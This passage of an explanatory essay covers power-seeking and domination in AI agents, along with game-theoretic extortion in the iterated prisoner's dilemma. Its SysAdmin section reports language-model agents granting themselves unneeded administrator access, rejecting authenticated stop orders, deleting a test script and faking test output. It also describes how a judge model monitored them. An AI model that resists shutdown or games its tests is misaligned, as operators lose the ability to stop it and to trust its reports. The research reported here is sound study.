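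He then proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has enough states, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would be an easy way to make agents harmless. Someone might object that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but they would then have to give up counting states, and so couldn't use the count to show that agents avoid shutdown. A defender could reply that an agent trained on real work would care about differences in the outside world, not between dreams. I find no flaw in that reply, but it relies on what training makes agents care about, which the theorem leaves out.

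Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by counting permuted rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and swapping those two values would turn him into a robber. That doesn't mean he could easily have been one, and adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit any of them. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that some permutations may be more likely than others. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming, but counting permutations can't establish that the chance is 50%. The theorems explain why power is useful, but we need evidence about trained agents to know how often they seek it.

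### Power that depends on other agents

In all these models the agent acts alone, and the rest of the world follows fixed rules. Stavrianos, in a research project that Turner supervised, extended the definition to games with several players. A player's power is now the most it could expect to earn, averaged over the goals it might have, given what everyone else is doing:

$$\text{Power}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

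Here $t_i$ is the player's goal, $a_i$ its action, $\sigma_{-i}$ the other players' strategies and $f_i$ its expected reward. A member of a project team has a lot of power if the others carry out every request, and very little if they sabotage the work. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants points can earn 5 a round against always-cooperate but at most 1 against always-defect, so the other player's strategy can reduce the player's maximum reward by four fifths.

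In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same amount. Stavrianos's main result is a proof that the players' total power is never less than that amount, and equals it only when they are in equilibrium. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one gets a point if the coins match while the other gets it if they differ. If both always show heads, the matching player wins every time, but the other could win every time by switching to tails. Each therefore has a power of 1, for a total of 2. If both toss their coins, neither can average more than half a point, so total power falls to 1.

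By this measure, a player's power depends on what the others do. Playing better leaves the others fewer mistakes to exploit, which reduces their power but doesn't increase the player's own. Stavrianos takes this as a sign that power becomes scarcer as agents grow more capable. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, starts from the idea that capable agents with conflicting aims will eventually compete for power.

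But conflict isn't inevitable. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all defer to anyone who asked for something else. Each friend can get any pizza on the menu, so they all have absolute power at once. Most interactions between AI agents will be mixed-motive games, which fall between the coin and pizza examples, and Stavrianos's theorem doesn't cover those. Turner has also added a warning to the work that reward functions shouldn't be treated as specifying an agent's goals. He argues that rewards shape what an agent learns to do, and this makes it even harder to use results about rewards to predict what trained systems will do.

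### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent can also take power from people without competing with them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant can cause this problem without detecting it.

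To study this, Yang and colleagues built small grid worlds with a user, an assistant that serves the user, and a bystander with goals of its own. They measure the bystander's influence by how much an observer could learn from its next three moves about where things will end up. If every sequence of moves leads to the same result, its influence is zero. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less influence across the game than it would with an assistant that acted at random. They prove that this happens when an assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to outweigh anything the bystander gains elsewhere.

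They trained assistants in 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. Some learned to increase the user's influence, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
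| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The results under the two objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and learns to stop them. The other kind of assistant already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to use the freeze. More capable assistants therefore didn't always do more harm, and the harm depended heavily on their objective.

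Some of the disempowerment came from inaction. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing, so the choice of baseline matters here as it does for threats.

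Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the influence of both the user and the bystander. In the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. Someone has to choose how much reward the user should give up for the bystander, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

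### Three meanings of domination

People use "domination" for at least three different things, and each can happen without the others.

An agent has a pairwise advantage when it earns more than its opponent. Always-defect has this advantage over tit-for-tat, but it declines in the mixed population described earlier, and its opponents can still choose any move.

A strategy takes over a population when it becomes the most common one. Tit-for-tat did this in the same population without ever outscoring an opponent in a match. It gave other players a reason to cooperate but couldn't stop them from defecting.

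An agent has control over others when it can decide what they may do. For example, a scheduling program that decides which of a hundred trading agents may use a server can shut out any of them, even though it earns nothing from the trades and there is only one copy of it. Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that even cooperating agents, if trained only to do well at a shared task, can concentrate power until one agent's failure or ill will could ruin the results for all of them.

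Evidence of one of these does not establish the others. An agent that wins every negotiation may be losing customers to less aggressive rivals, and millions of agents may use a strategy that gives none of them any authority. Control over others affects human safety most directly, because an agent that has it can limit what people can do about everything else.

### Power that nobody has used

Political philosophers in the republican tradition, notably Philip Pettit, understand domination as unchecked power to interfere in someone's life. A servant whose master could interfere at will is dominated even if the master is kind and never interferes. On this view, Alice dominates Bob as soon as she has the button, before she makes any demand.

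Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns this idea into a measure of power. He considers a person who takes advice from an AI system and follows it some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The person's power is what they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says:

$$\text{Guarantee}_u(\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\;\min_{m}\; V_u(\pi, m, \varepsilon)$$

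Here $V_u$ measures how good the outcome is by the person's own utility $u$. The person picks the policy $\pi$ that does best when the adviser's messages $m$ are as harmful as possible. Suppose someone can earn 1 point a round alone but follows the adviser in 30% of rounds, and the worst advice earns nothing. They can then guarantee an average of only 0.7 points a round. If the adviser is honest and competent, the person may still earn 1 point every round and never notice that the amount they can guarantee has fallen.

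Oberman's measure doesn't average over possible goals, so it avoids the objections to counting reward functions. But it assumes that the person completely ignores the advice in the other 70% of rounds, whereas real people often use advice to form their own plans. Reliance can also grow. In one of his examples, an adviser rewarded for the person's approval tries to make the person more dependent when sessions last sixteen rounds, but not when they last fifteen.

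The two multi-agent measures can produce opposite results. Stavrianos's definition takes the other players' actual strategies as given, so a servant with an obliging master has plenty of power. Oberman's depends on what would happen if the master turned hostile, so the same servant has very little. The deferential friends with the pizza would also lose their absolute power under Oberman's measure, since any of them could start to object.

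Control over others is a broader idea than republican domination because it includes power that is subject to checks. If the trading agents' owners can see why the scheduling program shut an agent out, appeal to a person and have the decision reversed, the program still has control but can't use it arbitrarily. If nobody can overrule the program, it also dominates them in the republican sense, even if its decisions have been fair so far.

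### Testing for power-seeking

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether language-model agents seek power when nobody asks them to. Azarm and colleagues had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, administer a Linux computer in an isolated test environment. One task was to create an account that could only read log files. A model that also gave itself unrestricted administrator access would be seeking power, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires.

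Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. There were four versions of the instructions: one warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, one told it that reviewers would look for shortcuts, one did both, and one did neither. Each model completed ten runs with each version, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models.

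Another language model read the records and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, an average rate of 1.82%. Human reviewers upheld 40 of the 51, which lowers the rate to about 1.4%. After this correction, the models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion than power-seeking, because it would finish one task and start the next without waiting for instructions. The threat of termination didn't increase the overall rate, but there were too few cases to detect small differences. Tasks that took 16 to 20 turns had a rate of 8.7%, compared with 1.0% for those that took five or fewer.

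The reviewers found no missed cases in the sample of unflagged tasks they checked, and Azarm and colleagues assumed that the rest of the 2,749 were clean too. To test the judge, they also told Gemini 2.5 Pro outright to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge could recognise blatant power-seeking, but not that it would catch subtle cases. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Azarm and colleagues had adjusted it to overlook unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice.

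The headline figure also leaves out how the models responded to orders to stop. Partway through some runs, a security alert told the model to abandon its task and gave the verification code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, sometimes demanding a signed message that the system could not provide. Azarm and colleagues scored this separately, as resistance to changes of goal, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. The refusals needn't mean that the models were trying to keep running, since a system administrator has reason to suspect an unexpected message, but in those runs an operator with the right code would still have failed to stop them.

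Other results bear on Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server, then deleted the script meant to test its work. GPT-5 mini wrote a fake program that output the answers needed to pass a test. Models that can explain why cheating is wrong may still cheat when a task is hard, so their answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of how they will act. But cheating on a test is very different from seizing power. At least over tasks this short, the low rate of power-seeking fits Thorstad's doubts better than it fits a strong default tendency to seek power.

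A test with one agent can't show much about domination. Nobody else was using the computer, so an agent that took extra memory or permissions deprived no one of them, and it had no rival to threaten or lock out. An agent may have reason to hoard resources only when others want them, as when several agents share a server. The test also couldn't detect the kind of harm that Yang and colleagues found, where an assistant does its job well and a bystander is worse off as a result. Detecting that harm would require measuring what other people and agents could do before and after the assistant acted.

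SysAdmin also measures only power that an agent takes without permission. The scheduling program could score zero because its operators gave it control. An agent could also score zero if it obediently helped a small group stage a coup, or if it was one of many agents that people came to rely on until they had little influence left.

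## How one player can enforce an unequal split

Both players in the prisoner's dilemma have the same moves and payoffs, and before 2012 game theorists generally assumed that neither could use a simple strategy to force an unfair share out of the other. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that such strategies exist. For example, one player can make its long-run gains three times as large as the other's, whatever the other player does.

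Press, a computational scientist, found these strategies by accident. As he recalls in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the result, he was searching by computer for stable strategies, and his program kept crashing at points that all lay on a plane. He had written the program on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects its own score, which is false on that plane. He showed this to Dyson, a physicist, who sent back the general equations a day later.

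### From four probabilities to two averages

Call the players X and Y, and write each outcome with X's move first. X plays a memory-one strategy, $(p_{CC}, p_{CD}, p_{DC}, p_{DD})$. Suppose for now that Y does too, with probabilities $q$ that put Y's own move first. The outcome of one round then determines the chances for the next. After CC, for instance, the next outcome is CC again with probability $p_{CC}\,q_{CC}$ and CD with probability $p_{CC}(1-q_{CC})$. A process like this, where the next state depends only on the current one, is a Markov chain. Except in a few special cases, the share of rounds that ends in each outcome settles down to a fixed number, however the game began. If these shares are $v_{CC}, v_{CD}, v_{DC}$ and $v_{DD}$, the average payoffs are

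$$s_X = 3v_{CC} + 5v_{DC} + v_{DD}, \qquad s_Y = 3v_{CC} + 5v_{CD} + v_{DD}.$$

The shares depend on all eight probabilities, so one would expect both players to influence both averages. Press and Dyson found a way of writing the averages that shows how X can get round this. For any quantity $f$ that takes one value in each outcome, they define the determinant

$$D(f) = \begin{vmatrix} p_{CC}q_{CC}-1 & p_{CC}-1 & q_{CC}-1 & f_{CC}\\ p_{CD}q_{DC} & p_{CD}-1 & q_{DC} & f_{CD}\\ p_{DC}q_{CD} & p_{DC} & q_{CD}-1 & f_{DC}\\ p_{DD}q_{DD} & p_{DD} & q_{DD} & f_{DD}\end{vmatrix}$$

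and the long-run average of $f$ is $D(f)/D(1)$. The second column contains only X's probabilities. A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another, so if X chooses probabilities that make the second column a multiple of the fourth, $f$ averages zero whatever Y's probabilities are. X can do this for some combinations of the two payoffs, $f = \alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma$. That forces a straight-line relation between the averages, and it is why Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant.

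### Why Y can't change the relation

There is a shorter proof that shows more clearly what is going on. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, takes it from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. It follows a single number, the probability that X cooperates. If X has just cooperated and the outcome was CC, that probability goes from 1 to $p_{CC}$, a change of $p_{CC}-1$. After CD it changes by $p_{CD}-1$. After DC and DD it starts from 0, so it changes by $p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$. Over a whole game these changes can't add up to more than 1 in either direction, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Spread over enough rounds, their average is therefore zero:

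$$v_{CC}(p_{CC}-1) + v_{CD}(p_{CD}-1) + v_{DC}\,p_{DC} + v_{DD}\,p_{DD} = 0.$$

X chooses all four coefficients in this equation, and Y can change the shares only in ways that keep it true. The proof holds however Y plays, even if Y remembers the whole game or switches strategies every round.

Suppose X wants Y to average exactly 2 points a round. Y's payoff minus 2 is 1, 3, −2 and −1 in the four outcomes. Dividing by −3 gives coefficients of −1/3, −1, 2/3 and 1/3, which correspond to the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). Against it, Y averages 2 whatever strategy it plays. X can hold Y to any average from 1 to 3, but can't fix its own. Other researchers had found these "equaliser" strategies in the 1990s. Press suggests that two players who both know about them could make a treaty in which each sets the other's score to 3. Neither could then raise its own score by cheating.

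Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, proved that among memory-one strategies, only zero-determinant and unconditional ones can enforce a straight-line relation between the two players' payoffs. Always-defect is unconditional, but its line slopes downward because the opponent earns less the more it cooperates. An extortioner needs an upward-sloping line, so that the opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's.

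### The extortion formula

Extortion in this sense means enforcing

$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1), \qquad \chi > 1.$$

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, so each side of the equation measures a surplus over what the players would get by both always defecting. The extortion factor $\chi$ is the ratio of X's surplus to Y's.

For $\chi = 3$, the quantity that has to average zero is X's surplus minus three times Y's. Press and Dyson's example strategy cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD:

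| Outcome (X first) | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's minus 3 × Y's | Change in X's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 − 1 = −4/26 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 − 1 = −13/26 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 − 0 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is the entry before it divided by 26. The strategy therefore makes X less likely to cooperate whenever Y gets more than a third of what X gets, and more likely whenever Y gets less. Even mutual cooperation makes X less likely to cooperate, because it splits the surplus evenly.

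The general recipe for these payoffs is

$$\big(1-2\phi(\chi-1),\;\; 1-\phi(4\chi+1),\;\; \phi(\chi+4),\;\; 0\big), \qquad 0 < \phi \le \tfrac{1}{4\chi+1},$$

where $\phi$ sets how strongly X reacts to each outcome. The example uses 1/26, the middle of the allowed range. With $\chi = 1$ and $\phi = 1/5$ the recipe gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat is thus a zero-determinant strategy that enforces equal payoffs.

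### Why the formula starts from mutual defection

One could measure the surplus from another payoff $\kappa$, so that X enforces $s_X - \kappa = \chi(s_Y - \kappa)$. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) calls $\kappa$ the baseline payoff and points out that it is what the strategy earns against a copy of itself.

X can't set the baseline below 1. If Y always defects, Y earns at least 1 point a round and X earns at most 1, but a lower baseline would require X to be ahead of Y even then. X can set it higher but would then sometimes earn less than Y, so only a baseline of exactly 1 guarantees that X never falls behind. This baseline is also why the strategy ends in zero, which means an extortioner never cooperates right after mutual defection, so Y has to risk earning nothing for a round to restart cooperation.

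### What the opponent earns

Suppose Y always cooperates. Every round is then either CC or DC. X stops cooperating with probability 4/26 after a CC round and starts again with probability 7/26 after a DC round, so in the long run it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Y earns 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. X earns 3 points in those seven rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. X's surplus is therefore 30/11 and Y's is 10/11, the required ratio of 3 to 1.

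If Y always cooperates, X averages 41/11 points and Y averages 21/11. Y would get 3 points from a fair partner, but no other reply to X would earn it more than 21/11. Every reply puts the two averages somewhere on the line $s_X - 1 = 3(s_Y - 1)$, which rises from 1 point each and leaves the range of payoffs that the game allows at exactly 41/11 and 21/11.

A simple learner would find its way there. The learner from the first section has a single probability $q$ of cooperating, and against this extortioner it averages $1 + 5q(3-q)/(13-2q)$ points a round, which rises all the way to $q = 1$:

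| Learner cooperates in | Learner earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

At every stage, the learner gains by cooperating a little more, and the extortioner gains three times as much. The extortioner could earn 5 points a round by always defecting against a partner that cooperated unconditionally, but a learner would then stop cooperating. The extortioner therefore takes less than it could from such a partner, so that the learner still has a reason to cooperate.

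The same consideration limits greed. Against full cooperation the averages are $(2+13\chi)/(2+3\chi)$ for X and $(12+3\chi)/(2+3\chi)$ for Y:

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |

However large the factor, X never gets more than 4.33, and Y's reward for cooperating shrinks towards nothing.

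Extortion earns nothing extra from opponents that can't be exploited, such as another extortioner, tit-for-tat or a constant defector. In all three matches, both players average 1 point a round. If two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each surplus has to be three times the other, which is possible only if both are zero. They eventually defect in the same round, and then neither cooperates again. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) identifies this as the main reason such strategies limit their own success, since an extortioner that spreads meets more of its own kind. Tit-for-tat equalizes payoffs, so both surpluses must again be zero. A constant defector also brings the extortioner down to mutual defection.

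### Generous strategies

If X moves the baseline up to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, the formula becomes

$$3 - s_X = \chi\,(3 - s_Y).$$

X still controls the relation but now accepts the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call these strategies generous, and Hilbe and colleagues call the players who use them compliers. One such strategy, with $\chi = 3$, is (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11). It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, usually defects after being exploited, and cooperates about a third of the time after mutual defection.

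The best reply to a generous strategy is also to cooperate, and it earns the opponent 3 points instead of 1.91. The two kinds of strategy differ most in what happens when the opponent doesn't cooperate. Each cell gives the average of the strategy at the top of the column, then its opponent's:

| Opponent | Extortioner, χ = 3 | Generous strategy, χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 |
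| Always defects | 1, 1 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Generous strategy, χ = 3 | 2.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |

The generous strategy averages more than the extortioner against three of the five opponents, even though it never earns more than its opponent and the extortioner never earns less. Knight, Harper and colleagues saw the same pattern in a tournament of 204 strategies (*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2024). An extortioner with a factor of 3 won 86% of its matches but came 202nd by points, averaging 1.81 a round, because 69% of its rounds ended in mutual defection. One generous strategy won no matches and came 31st, averaging 2.72 a round.

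### How long the game must last

The ratio is exact only as an average over an endless game. For finite games, *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) proved that the total expected deviation stays below a constant, regardless of the number of rounds. For the example strategy the constant is 26 points, so X's expected total surplus can differ from three times Y's by up to 26 points. That is at most 2.6 points a round in a game of ten rounds and 0.026 in a game of a thousand.

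A constant defector can use up the whole allowance. If X opens by cooperating, it cooperates twice on average before it stops, losing 2 points of surplus while Y gains 8. X's loss plus three times Y's gain is $2 + 3 \times 8 = 26$ points, which equals the allowance. An extortioner with a larger $\phi$ reacts faster and has a smaller allowance, which can be as low as 13 points for a factor of 3.

X can do better if it knows the chance that the game will continue after each round. In *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, Ichinose and Masuda (2017) showed how to adjust X's probabilities so that the ratio holds exactly for expected payoffs. With the usual payoffs, any extortion requires the chance of another round to be more than 1/2, and a factor of 3 requires at least 9/13, or an average of 3.25 rounds. At 9/13, X has to play (1, 0, 7/9, 0), and an extortioner in such a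 game must always defect in the first round. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) notes that uncertain endings restrict the available strategies and that it is unclear whether a longer memory would help.

These games are surprisingly short, but an opponent needs much more experience than they provide to learn which moves score best, so in practice learning takes longer than enforcement. In a 20-round record given by Knight and colleagues, an extortioner whose true probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD were 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 cooperated in 100%, 20%, 38% and 0% of cases. An opponent relying on that record would have formed a poor estimate of the extortioner's strategy.

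### Mistakes

Extortion also depends on X seeing Y's moves correctly. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) analysed games in which players sometimes misread each other's moves. X can still enforce an upward-sloping line, so that every gain for Y brings X a larger one, but X can no longer guarantee that it stays ahead. The paper calls this weak extortion, and the conditions for it get stricter as mistakes become more common.

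The strategy is vulnerable to misread moves because it requires X never to cooperate after mutual defection. If X mistakes Y's defection for cooperation, it will sometimes cooperate when it should have defected. In the example strategy, if X misreads one move in twenty, it cooperates in nearly 3% of rounds against a constant defector. X's average then falls slightly, to 0.97 points, while the defector, which refused the unequal split, averages 1.11.

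### An opponent that adapts for its own gain

The proofs fix the ratio between the players' surpluses but don't guarantee that Y will cooperate. If Y's surplus is zero, so is the extortioner's, so an extortioner profits only from an opponent that changes its behaviour to earn more.

Press and Dyson tested this by letting Y improve its strategy in small steps against X, an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they plot, and in many more they tried, X ended up with the most it could get, 3.94 points to Y's 1.59. They had no proof that this would always happen, but Chen and Zinger later supplied one for a subset of games. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extended that proof to games in which later rounds count for less. Whatever strategy Y starts with, if Y keeps making changes that earn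 it more until no change helps, it ends up cooperating in every round.

The proof requires mutual defection to give less than the average of the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. The usual payoffs meet this condition, since mutual defection gives 1 and the average is 2.5. If mutual defection gave 2.6, a constant defector would lower its score by starting to cooperate a little, so a learner that moved in small steps would never begin. The result also assumes that Y cares only about its own score. Every step towards cooperation with an extortioner helps X more than Y, and Akin points out that a player judged against its competitors would reject a change like that.

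Y might also realise that X could change its strategy. If Y refuses to cooperate, Y loses 0.91 points a round but X loses 2.73, so Y may hold out in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Human players often hold out against extortion. But holding out works only if X notices and can relent, so it fails against an X that has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch".

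Sigmund and Nowak, in their reply to Press and Dyson, object to calling the learner an "evolutionary" opponent, because an individual adapts and only a population evolves. Press and Dyson's title therefore suggests a broader result than their theorem, which covers one fixed player, X, against one learner. The theorem does not cover the case where X also learns.

### In what sense this is a threat

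X's strategy has the structure of a threat, although X sends no message and Y may never work out what X is doing. X demands that Y cooperate in every round while X cooperates in only seven out of eleven. If Y refuses, X harms Y by cooperating less often. After a round in which Y exploits X, X's chance of cooperating falls from 11/13 to 1/2, and it falls to zero if Y keeps defecting. X is committed to carrying out the threat because these probabilities are fixed. Y learns about the threat from its payoffs, as the target of implicit extortion does.

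Such a strategy is a threat only when compared with mutual cooperation, even though the formula measures how much each player gains over mutual defection. Calling it extortion therefore assumes that a partner owes something like an even split.

X's threat is easier to believe than Alice's. Pressing the button costs Alice $500 at once, whereas defecting always earns X more in the current round. X loses cooperation later by punishing, but a program or a short-sighted agent may not take that loss into account.

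## Whether extortioners take over a population

An extortioner never earns less than its opponent, but a strategy spreads only if its average earnings against every kind of player, including copies of itself, exceed the population's average. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, give an example of a strategy that outscores its opponent but still dies out. They matched an equaliser strategy, which holds every opponent to 2 points a round, against win-stay, lose-shift, the rule (1, 0, 0, 1) that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The equaliser wins these matches by an average of 2.45 points to 2. But win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 points from one another while equalisers earn only 2, and the equalisers died out whether they started as 10% or 90% of the population.

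### Why extortioners stop at four ninths

The extortioner from the previous section, with an extortion factor χ of 3, has the same problem with its own kind. The table gives the row player's average points per round:

| | vs always-cooperate | vs always-defect | vs tit-for-tat | vs extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.91 |
| Always-defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
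| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 3.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A strategy invades a population if a few newcomers using it earn more than the residents and so become more common. Extortioners can invade unconditional cooperators, because a lone extortioner earns 3.73 points a round while the cooperators around it earn about 3. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often. If they make up a fraction $x$ of the population and everyone plays everyone, the averages are

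$$\text{extortioner: } x + \tfrac{41}{11}(1-x), \qquad \text{cooperator: } \tfrac{21}{11}x + 3(1-x).$$

Extortioners earn $(8 - 18x)/11$ points a round more than cooperators, where $x$ is the extortioners' share of the population. This lead shrinks to zero at $x = 4/9$. Extortioners become more common below that share and less common above it, so the population settles at four extortioners to five cooperators. Both then earn 2.52 points a round, less than the 3 that everyone earned before the first extortioner arrived.

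For other extortion factors, the same calculation gives a share of $2(\chi-1)/(2\chi+3)$:

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioners' final share | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 2.79 |
| 3 | 44% | 2.52 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.13 |
| 10 | 78% | 1.68 |

Greedier extortioners end up with more of the population, because their victims earn hardly more than extortioners earn from each other. Those with an extortion factor above 3.5 become the majority, which counts as a takeover, but they earn less than they would as cooperators among cooperators.

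Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, found a similar stable mixture in the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player a larger benefit $b$. The ratio of extortioners to cooperators in the mixture is $c(\chi-1)$ to $b+c$. With $b=3$, $c=1$ and an extortion factor $\chi$ of 3, extortioners make up a third of the population.

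### Who can invade the mixture

Such a mixture lasts only as long as no third strategy enters the population. Against extortioners, a constant defector and an extortioner both earn 1 point, but against cooperators the defector earns 5 points and the extortioner 3.73. In the mixture with four ninths extortioners, a defector averages 3.22 points while everyone else averages 2.52. Defectors have this advantage at any extortion factor, so they can always invade.

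If the cooperators then die out, defectors and extortioners all earn 1 point a round against each other, and selection favours neither. A cooperator who arrives later earns 1.91 from each extortioner and nothing from each defector, so it does better than the residents only if more than 52% of them are extortioners. Extortioners therefore need cooperators in order to earn more than 1 point a round, but they can't stop defectors from exploiting those cooperators.

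Extortioners can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players. An extortioner earns 1 point a round there, while the residents earn nearly 3 each. Occasional mistakes would lower the residents' average to 2.25, which is still more than twice what the extortioner earns. Tit-for-tat can also displace a population of extortioners. The first tit-for-tat player does no better than the extortioners around it, but once there are two, they earn 3 points from each other.

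Generous strategies do even better against extortioners in a population, although the one from the previous section averages only 1.5 points to the extortioner's 2.5 when the two meet. Extortioners earn only 1 from each other, so a generous newcomer to their population earns more than they do. In a generous population, an extortioner earns 2.5, less than the 3 that residents earn from each other. Stewart and Plotkin found that such generous strategies replace extortioners and dominate in large populations.

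### Extortion as a route to cooperation

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also simulated populations in which players occasionally copy someone earning more or switch to another strategy at random. When the available strategies were always-defect, win-stay-lose-shift and an extortioner with a factor of 2, extortioners were never the most common, but they changed which of the other two prevailed.

When a cooperator gives up 1 point to give the other player 3, win-stay, lose-shift must make up at least half the population to gain on defectors. Its players earn 2 points a round from each other but lose an average of half a point a round to a defector, who exploits them every second round. A population of defectors can therefore stay stuck for a long time. Extortioners can end this because they earn nothing among defectors, as defectors themselves do, so their numbers can grow by chance, which biologists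 call neutral drift. Once extortioners are common, win-stay, lose-shift players can spread, because they earn 0.42 points a round from an extortioner while extortioners earn nothing from each other. The extortioner gets 0.84 from the same match but has too few such matches to keep up. In large enough populations, win-stay, lose-shift then takes over, and constant defectors can't displace it. Tit-for-tat can also start this process, and did so slightly better than extortioners.

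Hilbe and colleagues then let new players adopt any memory-one strategy, drawing ten million of them at random. In populations of more than about 10, selection did not favour extortion: the population spent no more time near extortionate strategies than chance would predict. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold was about 20. Larger populations mostly played something close to win-stay, lose-shift and earned more on average. With those same payoffs, a constant defector can average 3 points a round against exact win-stay, lose-shift, as much as players using that strategy earn from one another. The successful variants were harder to exploit because they cooperated after mutual defection only about two thirds of the time.

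Adaptive dynamics, a mathematical method, shows why extortion is temporary. It assumes that everybody in a population plays almost the same strategy and works out which small change would raise a player's payoff. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe and colleagues applied it to all memory-one strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. In a very large population of extortioners, a player who gives in slightly more than the rest earns more than they do, because that player gets something from each of them while they get nothing from one another. The population therefore moves step by step from extortion to generosity, as long as the strategies make one player's payoff rise with the other's. If the strategies make it fall, the population moves towards constant defection instead.

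In a generous population, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. The population can cycle from defection through extortion to generosity, then through unconditional cooperation back to defection.

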